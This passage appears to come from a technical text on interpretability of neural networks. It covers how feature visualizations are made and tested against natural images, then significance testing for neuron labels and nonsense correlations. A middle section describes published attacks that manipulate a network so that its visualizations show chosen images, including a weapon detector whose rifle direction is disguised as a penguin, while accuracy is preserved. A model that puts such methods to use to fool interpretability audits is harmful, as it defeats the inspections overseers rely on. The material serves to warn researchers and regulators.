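A researcher can create an image that activates a unit instead of searching a dataset for one. Feature visualization starts with random noise and gradually changes the pixels until the image activates the unit strongly. The researcher then reads an explanation from the finished image, for example labeling the unit "dog" if the image is full of snouts and floppy ears.

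The method doesn't depend on which photographs are in a dataset. However, some of what the synthetic image contains may come from the procedure that made it, and the unit may respond to ordinary photographs in ways that the image doesn't show.

### Making an image that activates a unit

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version of the method that most later studies test. The researcher first chooses an objective, such as the activation of one neuron, the average activation of a whole channel, or the score for an output class. The gradient of the objective gives, for every pixel, how much the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Each pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and the process repeats:

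$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\nabla f(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ is the objective and $\epsilon$ is the step size.

As an invented example, take a unit whose only inputs are two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and which computes $3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is $(3, -1)$. Starting from two grey pixels at 0.5, a step of size 0.1 along the gradient gives 0.8 and 0.4, and the activation rises from 1 to 2. A few more steps lead to a white pixel beside a black one, the input that activates the unit most.

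In a real network, the same procedure mostly produces noise. The image fills with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. To get a readable picture, researchers add a regularizer $R$, which penalizes images that look unnatural in some chosen way:

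$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\bigl[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

A common choice penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, let $R$ be $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and its weight $\lambda$ be 2. The best image is now a white pixel beside a light grey one at 0.75. Because of the penalty, someone looking at this image would probably conclude that the unit responds to bright areas, although it still responds to contrast.

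Olah and colleagues order the options by how strongly they constrain the image. Blurring the image or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise but also real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step means that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest option uses a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. This gives the most photographic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second model. For their own images, Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. They also adjusted the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, and scaled the frequencies so that fine detail didn't dominate.

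Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express the problem in terms of probability. Maximizing $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the single most probable image when probability is proportional to

$$e^{f(x)} \times e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely before anyone considers the unit. The choice of regularizer sets this prior, and the finished image reflects both factors.

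### Natural images as the baseline

To be worth making, a visualization should tell people more about a unit than a few photographs that activate it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel (also called a feature map) and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one with very high activation and the other with very low activation, and had to pick the one with high activation. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

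| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, repeated | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One highest only | 23 | about 65% | 73% |

The synthetic images did help, since participants did little better than chance without any reference images. But in every arrangement they did better with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

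Participants' inexperience and the choice of channels explain little of the synthetic images' weak performance. Experts on this type of network did no better than lay participants. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly higher scores than random channels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A more serious objection is that natural reference images had an unfair advantage because people were also judging natural images. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a unit behaves on natural inputs. This reply is reasonable for the claim that a unit is active when a concept is present, but less convincing for the claim that the activation depends on the concept. If a unit responds to dogs and most dogs in the dataset stand on grass, a participant can pick the right photograph by looking for grass.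 The reference photographs would then score highly partly because grass happens to appear with dogs in the dataset.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Olah and colleagues had claimed that the main advantage of their method was avoiding such coincidences, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." If a dog's eye is enough to activate a unit, the synthetic image should contain eyes and leave out the rest of the dog.

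Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. They placed a plain square over the region whose loss reduced the activation most in one copy, and over the region whose loss reduced it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knew which part of the photograph caused the activation should be able to do this.

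Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units of Inception V1 with 323 people recruited online. Each person saw only one type of reference image: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The researchers also worked out how well some simple rules would do without reference images.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
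| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed images or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: pick the copy with less of the main object covered | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose square hides the more uniform region | 63% |

People who had seen nothing about the unit were right 60% of the time, so the baseline here is 60% rather than the 50% expected by chance. Units in an image classifier tend to respond to the conspicuous parts of a picture, and people can guess this without seeing any examples. Synthetic images raised accuracy about seven percentage points above that baseline, and ordinary photographs raised it just as much. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only one to six points, so careless answers don't explain the low scores.

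But the test was hard for other reasons. A square of fixed size often covers the important part badly, and for some pictures the two copies had similar activations. People did better when the activations differed more. The margins of error were three to five points, so the experiment could also have missed a small advantage for either kind of image. It found no sign of the large advantage that would follow from the argument about causes.

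### Larger and newer models

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, for instance because a network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the choice between two whole photographs for 767 units from nine models. The models had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on from about a million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

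None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People scored around 80% for every model when they had photographs as references. Synthetic images were less helpful for every model. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version of the same network, which fits the idea that noise-like patterns are part of the problem. Photographs were still much more helpful.

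Researchers had refined the method mainly on GoogLeNet. The method's settings may not suit other designs, which could partly explain why the synthetic images were weaker on newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the pressure towards varied images separately for each model, but they couldn't revisit every choice.

The scores of 80% also came from the easiest possible question, in which the two photographs had nearly the highest and lowest activations in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the researchers then drew the photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activations, which are still extreme. Scores fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. A unit could respond to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones, in which case references showing only the first would mislead. The researchers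 looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit can respond to different things within one smooth distribution.

### Altering a network to change its visualizations

These experiments used trained networks without modifying them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether someone with access to a network could make its visualizations show anything they wanted without changing how it classified photographs.

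Their first method relies on the fact that a half-finished visualization looks nothing like a photograph. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and wired it into the network. Suppose one unit, with activation $F$, responds to feathers, and another, with activation $D$, responds to doughnuts. Let $E$ be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization, and let $k$ be a very large number. The new unit computes

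$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\bigl(0,\; F - k(1-E)\bigr)$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualization, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception V1, and also made its units show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

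Their second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that stay at zero until a unit's activation exceeds the highest value seen on photographs. This works because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. In one layer of ResNet-50, the method made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing accuracy.

An inspector could notice extra parts like these in the network's design. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided adding any. They retrained the existing weights so that, between the starting noise and a chosen target image, the unit's activation has the shape of a smooth hill with the target at the top:

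$$f(q) = C - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q_{\text{target}} - q\rVert^2$$

The gradient on this hill is $\gamma(q_{\text{target}} - q)$, so it always points at the target, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, fifty steps remove more than 99% of the distance. A second part of the training objective keeps activations on real photographs close to their original values. The proof covers only gradient ascent without regularizers, but the attack also largely worked with them. In ResNet-50, the visualization of the "wolf spider" unit took on the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian, while overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

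To show where this would matter, Bareeva and colleagues also trained a weapon detector on data that labelled assault rifles as harmless, then altered it so that the visualization of its assault-rifle direction looked like a penguin. The direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly. An auditor who relied on the visualization would not know that the detector had a rifle direction.

The photographs that most activated the direction still revealed the attack, because none of the top 100 showed a penguin and the lists from before and after the attack largely overlapped. Checking natural images is therefore an easy but incomplete safeguard. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) introduces an attack that changes the synthetic and natural examples together. Bareeva and colleagues question whether such an attack leaves the unit's function intact, because it preserves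 the network's accuracy without explicitly preserving its internal activations. If the unit really has begun to respond to different photographs, the new examples are an accurate description of it.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a doughnut circuit, so for researchers studying their own networks, these attacks prove only that a visualization can fail to match a unit's behaviour on photographs. They also give a regulator inspecting someone else's network a practical reason not to accept visualizations as evidence.

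### Comparing how layers process visualizations and photographs

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a milder version of the same separation in an unaltered network. They used the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class. If the visualization of the "cat" unit captures how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

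For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a class's visualization and the activations for photographs of that class. They rescaled it so that 1, the ceiling, is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0, the null model, is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as similar to the synthetic cat as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

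Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This is well supported as a claim about the path images take through the network, for the method and layer they tested. The label someone reads from a visualization could still be right. The unit's correct label is "cat" by construction, and a visualization covered in cat-like features would lead people to that label whichever path the visualization takes through the network. A careful sketch of a cat might fail the same check in the early layers. The failure matters more when a researcher uses visualizations of intermediate units to work out the steps a network takes to recognize something.

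Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a person could infer from a perfect visualization. Suppose the person knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they always guess the midpoint, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the same information guarantees a smaller error. The person also has no guaranteed way to tell whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

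Two simple units show why. One computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the other computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each unit's activation is highest, at 1, when both inputs are 1 and lowest, at 0, when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. Of the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, only very restricted ones avoid this problem, such as a straight line with a single input or a function known to change very slowly.

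The theorem concerns guarantees, so visualizations could still be informative about most units in practice, and the 82% in the first experiment suggests that they often are. The same reasoning applies to explanations based only on a dataset's top examples.

### Newer methods

Recent work has mostly tried to make the images look more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until its activations are distributed like those of a set of real images, within each channel of several layers, instead of maximizing the activation. The real images are photographs of the class when the target is an output class, and the image patches that activate the neuron most when it is a hidden neuron. For hidden neurons, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the neuron's response, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture just because it surrounds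 most birds.

The older images of ResNet-50's output classes were poor, as the table shows. It gives the share of visualizations that each of two models assigned to the intended class. One of the two, CLIP, is separate from ResNet-50 and was trained on captioned images.

| Images | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO, a 2023 refinement | 29.4% | 12.9% |
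| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

In a study, 58 participants also described VITAL's images more accurately than those of the older methods. However, VITAL begins with real images of the right kind, so its results would be expected to resemble them. In one task, participants judged how well the visualization of a hidden neuron matched the image patches that most activated it, and VITAL uses such patches as its target. Good scores on that task show that the method works as designed, but they can't show that the picture adds anything to the patches. Any coincidence in the patches may also carry over into the picture.

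Zhou and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as an explicit prior. Their method samples images from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the generator assigns to an image and $\beta$ controls how strongly the unit influences the result. They tested it on 100 latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the vision model DINOv3. Raters scored how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the set. The human average was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for another diffusion method.

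Those ratings measure clarity, and a clear picture can still misrepresent what the unit responds to. An image generator produces recognizable objects even without guidance from a unit. A useful control would be to show raters images made for a different latent and have them predict which photographs activate the original one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that affects the model but looks unnatural.

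Researchers are applying feature visualization to new kinds of network before agreeing on how to test it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends it to units inside diffusion models but evaluates the results only qualitatively, because there is still no accepted measure of whether a person can interpret them.

### Using visualizations to form hypotheses

The best argument for visualization is that it suggests hypotheses to test. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a single synthetic image for one GoogLeNet channel had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better explanation. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon whose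 colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly supported this.

The same technique can reveal that a unit responds to several unrelated things. For another channel, it produced images of cats, foxes and cars. But forcing the images to differ can also introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes.

Visualizations can also suggest that a unit would respond to inputs missing from a dataset. The experiments with human participants aren't evidence against this use, because people had to judge only photographs, some of them partly covered. If a visualization leads a researcher to suspect that a unit would respond to a striped dog, the researcher can test this by editing a photograph and measuring the activation.

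*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares two ways of fitting a direction to a concept, one based on a classifier and the other on segmentation, which marks where an object is in an image. In the visualizations, the classifier's directions seemed to include more background, with more water around boats, road around cars and grass around horses. Matched controls can test this impression. If the "boat" direction partly encodes water, photographs of an empty sea should activate it.

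These comparisons support the claim that a visualization gives people some information about the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations. The claims that it is more informative than a handful of photographs, or that it isolates what causes the activation, have not held up. A striking image also doesn't show that training produced the response, since researchers have obtained face-like images from untrained networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. A synthetic image full of fur and whiskers would be a good reason to test the pet neuron on fur coats, wolves and hairless cats.

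## Working out what chance and searching would produce

The pet neuron's 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score came from listing all 20 possible choices of three pictures. With thousands of inputs there are too many choices to list, but a computer can sample them at random and count how often a random choice scores at least as well as the neuron.

### The Monte Carlo p-value

The same recipe works for any score and any null model:

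1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that measures how well the unit fits the claim. It could be the correlation between the unit's activations and the label "pet".
2. Compute the statistic on the real data and call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Draw a dataset or a network from the null model, repeat the whole analysis on it, and record the statistic. Do this $B$ times to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Compute

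$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If two of 99 null results are at least as large as the real one, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

The added 1 counts the real result. If the null model is true, the real result is one more draw from it, so it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $B+1$ results. With 20 null draws, it ranks first by chance one time in 21, or about 5% of the time. Without the added 1, the researcher would report a p-value of zero in those cases. *Exact testing with random permutations* shows that the correction amounts to counting the original data as one of the shuffles. When a researcher can list every arrangement, the list already includes the original, so the added 1 is unnecessary. This is why the pet neuron's p-value is exactly 1/20.

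With $B$ null draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 draws and about 0.0099 for 100. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends this test and tries it on probes of BERT, points out that the limit on false positives holds for any $B$. A small $B$ makes the p-value coarser and real effects harder to detect.

"The whole analysis" in step 3 includes any selection the researcher makes. A researcher who reports the best of 1,000 units also has to select the best of 1,000 units in every null draw.

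### When shuffling the labels is valid

The most common null model for a single unit is a permutation test, which keeps the unit's activations and randomly reassigns the concept labels among the inputs. This preserves the number of positive labels and the distribution of activations, so the test needs no special formula for rare concepts or mostly inactive units. But it assumes that every reassignment would have been equally likely if the unit and the concept were unrelated.

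Photographs drawn independently satisfy that assumption. Neighbouring tokens, successive video frames and pictures from a single website usually don't, because they resemble each other.

Suppose there are 20 documents of 1,000 tokens each, ten of them about law. A unit that responds to British spelling is active throughout ten documents, and seven of those happen to be about law. Over the 20,000 tokens, its correlation with "law" is 0.4. If the tokens were independent, chance correlations would typically be about 0.007, so shuffling the labels token by token would practically never produce 0.4. But the researcher has only 20 independent observations, one per document. When the labels of whole documents are shuffled, seven or more of the unit's ten documents are labeled "law" about 9% of the time.

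### Neurons that followed the price of Bitcoin

Neuroscientists face this problem whenever they compare two signals that change slowly. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule named the result a "nonsense correlation". The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a mouse that sees a stimulus mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right. If the electrode drifts and loses a neuron around the time of the switch, the neuron will seem to respond to stimuli on the left.

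Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, demonstrated the problem with 40,010 neurons recorded in 58 mice. He compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the concurrent price of Bitcoin or Ethereum, which the mice had no access to.

| Test | Neurons with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Standard test against random numbers | 4.9% |
| Standard test against Bitcoin's price | 70.5% |
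| The same, with a Bonferroni correction | 34.7% |
| Shuffling the prices | 41.5% |
| Comparing with prices from other dates | 5.6% |
| Shifting the prices earlier or later within the session | 4.2% |

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, failed here because the p-values going into it were wrong. Ordinary shuffling failed because it destroyed the slow trends in the prices, and those trends caused most of the correlations. When Meijer filtered out the trends, the number of significant neurons fell sharply.

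The same mistake may have affected reports of neurons in the striatum that track "action values", meaning how much reward an animal expects from each action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran the usual analysis on recordings unrelated to the action values being tested. The analysis wrongly detected action values in 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats, and 43% from two reward-related areas in rats. These shares were comparable to those reported for the striatum.

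### Shuffling documents and shifting sequences

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared possible remedies on simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly. He generated ten neurons over 200 trials, independently of the animal's simulated behaviour. A standard test still found a significant relationship in every one of 1,000 simulations. Three methods kept false positives near or below the intended 5%, and each has a counterpart for neural networks:

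| Method | Counterpart for a network | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw a variable that the experimenter randomized | Decide at random which inputs get the concept, then redraw those decisions | Control over the inputs |
| Pair each session's neural activity with the behaviour from another session | Pair each document's activations with another document's labels | At least five comparable documents, since five allow 120 orderings |
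| Shift one sequence relative to the other | Slide the labels along the text | One sequence whose statistics don't depend on position |

The first is the most reliable, and neural network researchers can nearly always use it. For example, they could write 200 sentence frames, flip a coin to decide whether each one mentions a pet, and compare the real result with the results for new sets of coin flips. If earlier outputs influence later inputs, as in a conversation with a language model, simply redrawing the coin flips no longer works. Harris and Miller (2023) describe an exact test for the equivalent case in animals, where the next stimulus depends on what the subject just did, in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*.

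The second method requires documents of the same length, unless the researcher reduces each one to a single number, such as the unit's average activation. Documents from the same source may also need to move together.

Shifting works best without wrapping the end of the sequence around to the start. Wrapping creates an artificial jump where the two ends meet, which makes the shifted data fit worse and the real data look better than they should. The conservative version of Harris's test used shifts of up to 19 trials in either direction and required the unshifted pairing to beat all 38 shifted ones. It gave false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations.

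Cross-validation, which fits a predictor on one part of the data and tests it on another, did not solve the problem. When Harris split the trials at random, unrelated neurons seemed to predict behaviour in 100% of simulations. Splitting the session into continuous blocks lowered the rate only to 54% for one kind of behaviour and 92% for another. By the same logic, a researcher who trains on half the tokens of a document and tests on the other half is not testing on independent data.

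### How large a correlation a search can produce

Even with independent inputs and a valid null model, the best of many units will score higher than a typical one. This effect is easy to estimate for correlations.

If a unit and a concept are unrelated, their correlation over $n$ independent inputs is approximately normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 inputs the standard deviation is 0.032. Among $m$ unrelated units, the largest correlation should be near the level that only one of them is expected to exceed:

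$$m \cdot P(Z > z) = 1, \qquad r_{\max} \approx \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For 10,000 units, $z$ is 3.72, which gives a correlation of 0.118. The average maximum is slightly higher, at about 3.85 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.12. Testing the same units against 1,000 concepts gives 10 million pairs, and the average maximum rises to about 5.3 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.17.

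| Independent inputs | Largest chance correlation, 10,000 units | Largest chance correlation, 10 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Making the search a thousand times larger raises the maximum chance correlation by less than half, while using fewer inputs raises it a lot. With 1,000 independent inputs, a correlation of 0.5 is therefore far too high to be due to chance, even after a huge search, but 0.15 could easily be the highest of several million chance correlations.

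The normal approximation breaks down for rare concepts and sparse latents. Suppose a concept appears in three of 1,000 inputs and each latent is also active on three. A latent that shares a single input with the concept has a correlation of 0.33. About 90 of 10,000 unrelated latents would share one by chance, so the 0.12 in the table would be badly misleading. Shuffling the labels gives the right answer here without the approximation.

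### Correcting for the search

One remedy is to apply the search to the null model too. The researcher shuffles the labels once, computes the correlation of all 10,000 units with the shuffled labels, and keeps only the largest. Repeating this 99 times gives 99 maxima. A unit whose correlation with the real labels exceeds all 99 has a p-value of 0.01 that already accounts for the search. A Bonferroni correction would require each unit to reach a p-value of 0.000005 to keep the overall error rate at 5%, which would take at least 199,999 shuffles. The maximum also handles near-duplicate units correctly, because each shuffle applies to all units. If the search also covers concepts that differ greatly in frequency, the rarest ones will dominate the maximum unless the researcher first puts the results on a common scale.

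Both corrections limit the chance of even one false discovery. A researcher who wants a long list of candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the average share of the list that is wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable rate, and reports the first $k$. If 400 of 10,000 units have p-values of 0.004 or less, chance would produce at most about 40 of those, so the list meets a 10% target.

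This correction also needs valid p-values. When Meijer replaced the standard test with one that used prices from other dates, 0.07% of the neurons remained significant after the correction, and when he shifted the prices, none did.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls false discoveries with a different method, called knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other latents but is made without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives all the latents and copies. If a latent is unrelated to the label, it and its copy should be equally likely to be the more useful one to the classifier. The number of copies that are much more useful than their latents therefore estimates how many latents are much more useful than their copies by chance.

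Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in a small language model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target of 10%, the method selected 129 latents for predicting whether a review was positive. Its selection rule allows at most 11 copies to have won by the same margin.

A latent can fail the test and still carry relevant signal, because the classifier may not have used it if a similar latent carried the same information. The test therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. The guarantee also assumes that latents follow a normal distribution, which fits poorly because their values are mostly zero. The selected latents' scores were 5.4 times larger on average than the others', but this adds no evidence because Enkhbayar selected them for having high scores.

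The simplest way to avoid that kind of circularity is to choose the unit on one dataset and test it on another. The best of 10,000 unrelated units will have a correlation of about 0.12 on the first 1,000 inputs, but its correlation on 1,000 new ones will average zero. Since the second dataset tests only one unit, a correlation above about 0.05 is significant. The second dataset also gives a fair estimate of how strong the relationship is, whereas luck usually inflates the best score in a search. Held-out selection mattered in a dispute over face units in untrained networks, which "Comparing the network with untrained and randomized copies" describes.

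The two datasets must not share documents or other sources. The second dataset is no longer a fair test if the researcher sees the result, revises the explanation and tests it again on the same inputs. New data don't remove a correlation present in both datasets, such as pets usually being indoors.

### Explanations, prompts and layers count too

Researchers usually report how many units they examined, but the search also includes every other choice they made after looking at results. Trying ten sets of prompts and ten layers would increase the 10 million pairs to a billion and raise the largest correlation expected by chance on 1,000 inputs from 0.17 to 0.19.

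Combining concepts enlarges the search much faster. From 1,473 labels a researcher can form more than a million pairs of the form "dog or llama" and about 530 million triples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a larger and more complex set of possible explanations makes it more likely that a false one will fit.

When a language model writes the explanation, nobody can count the descriptions it might have written instead. The researcher can still have it explain shuffled activations and score those explanations the same way, or score the real explanation on inputs that the language model was not given.

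### Significance tests for neuron labels

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method for labeling neurons with a built-in significance test. INVERT searches for the label with the highest AUC, which here is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the standard Mann-Whitney U test, so every label comes with a p-value.

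INVERT's search used 50,000 photographs and 1,473 labels. Of the labels, 1,000 were classes with 50 photographs each and 473 were broader categories. For one neuron in a vision model, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels INVERT selected all had p-values below 0.005.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the test assumes that each label was chosen in advance. For a class of 50 images, chance AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If a neuron ranked images at random, the best of 1,000 classes would therefore have an AUC of about 0.63 and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.001, so that neuron would pass the test too. To correct for the search, the researcher could shuffle the neuron's activations among the images, rerun the label search each time, and compare the real best AUC with the best AUC from each shuffle.

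Many of INVERT's labels would easily remain significant after such a correction. One neuron's label, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", had an AUC of 0.96, about 19 standard deviations above chance. INVERT also found the correct class for 73% to 87% of output neurons in three image classifiers, while the older method Network Dissection found it for about 19% to 20%.

A label can pass a significance test and still be wrong if a better label isn't among the candidates. INVERT first labeled one neuron "African chameleon", and that label passed the test. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

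INVERT uses inverse AUC, which failed the missing-labels check and barely penalizes labels that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUCs usually belonged to single, small classes, and added a minimum label size to obtain broader explanations.

A weak relationship can have a tiny p-value. If a concept appears in 5,000 of 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.55 is more than 11 standard deviations above chance, even though an image with the concept would activate the neuron more than an image without it only 55% of the time. With enough inputs, almost any slight association becomes significant, so researchers should report the effect size along with the p-value.

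A latent strongly associated with a concept may also have little effect on the model's output when it is changed. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and measured the effect of changing them on another 1,755. In one example, the language model Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed this probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but across four models, latents chosen by association had smaller effects on held-out prompts than latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output.

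### Error bounds and sets of labels

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a label's measured score can be from its true score when a method searches over a list $C$ of labels. For AUC, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every label is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

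where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. The number of labels appears only inside the logarithm, so a longer list costs little, but a rare concept costs a great deal. With INVERT's 1,473 labels and 50,000 images, and $\delta$ set to 0.05, the bound is 0.035 for a concept in 10% of images and 0.33 for a class with 50 images. The second figure is too large to be of much use. It is a worst-case guarantee, however, and the chance AUC of 0.63 worked out above suggests that typical errors are much smaller. The bound assumes independent inputs, so it would be too optimistic for neighbouring tokens.

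Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of labels instead of only the top one. Their method resamples the original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeats the labeling on each sample. It then collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

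A set with several labels is a useful warning that the data don't distinguish between them. Having only one label in the set is weaker evidence that it is right, because the method's guarantee assumes the correct label is on the list and scores higher than all the others by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all resample the same images.

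## Ruling out low-level image properties

A neuron that passes the tests for luck may still respond to fur, indoor light or a subject in the middle of the frame rather than to pets. A simple program can measure most of these low-level properties without recognizing what is in the picture. The null model here is a unit that responds only to such properties.

| Property | What it measures | How it could pass for "pet" |
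|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Average brightness | Indoor photographs may be darker than outdoor ones |
| Contrast | Spread of brightness around the average | A black dog stands out on a pale carpet |
| Colour | Hue and saturation | Many coats are brown or cream |
| Spatial frequency | How fine the detail is | Fur is full of fine lines |
| Edge orientation | How many edges lie at each angle | Rooms have many vertical and horizontal edges |
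| Texture | Statistics of a surface pattern | Fur has a distinctive pattern, but so does a fur coat |
| Size | Share of the frame that the object fills | Owners photograph pets from close up |
| Position | Where the object is in the frame | Owners put pets in the centre |

### Matching, scrambling and texforms

Luminance and contrast are the easiest properties to match. If a picture's pixels have an average brightness $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, the researcher replaces each pixel $x$ with

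$$x' = M + S\,\frac{x-m}{s}$$

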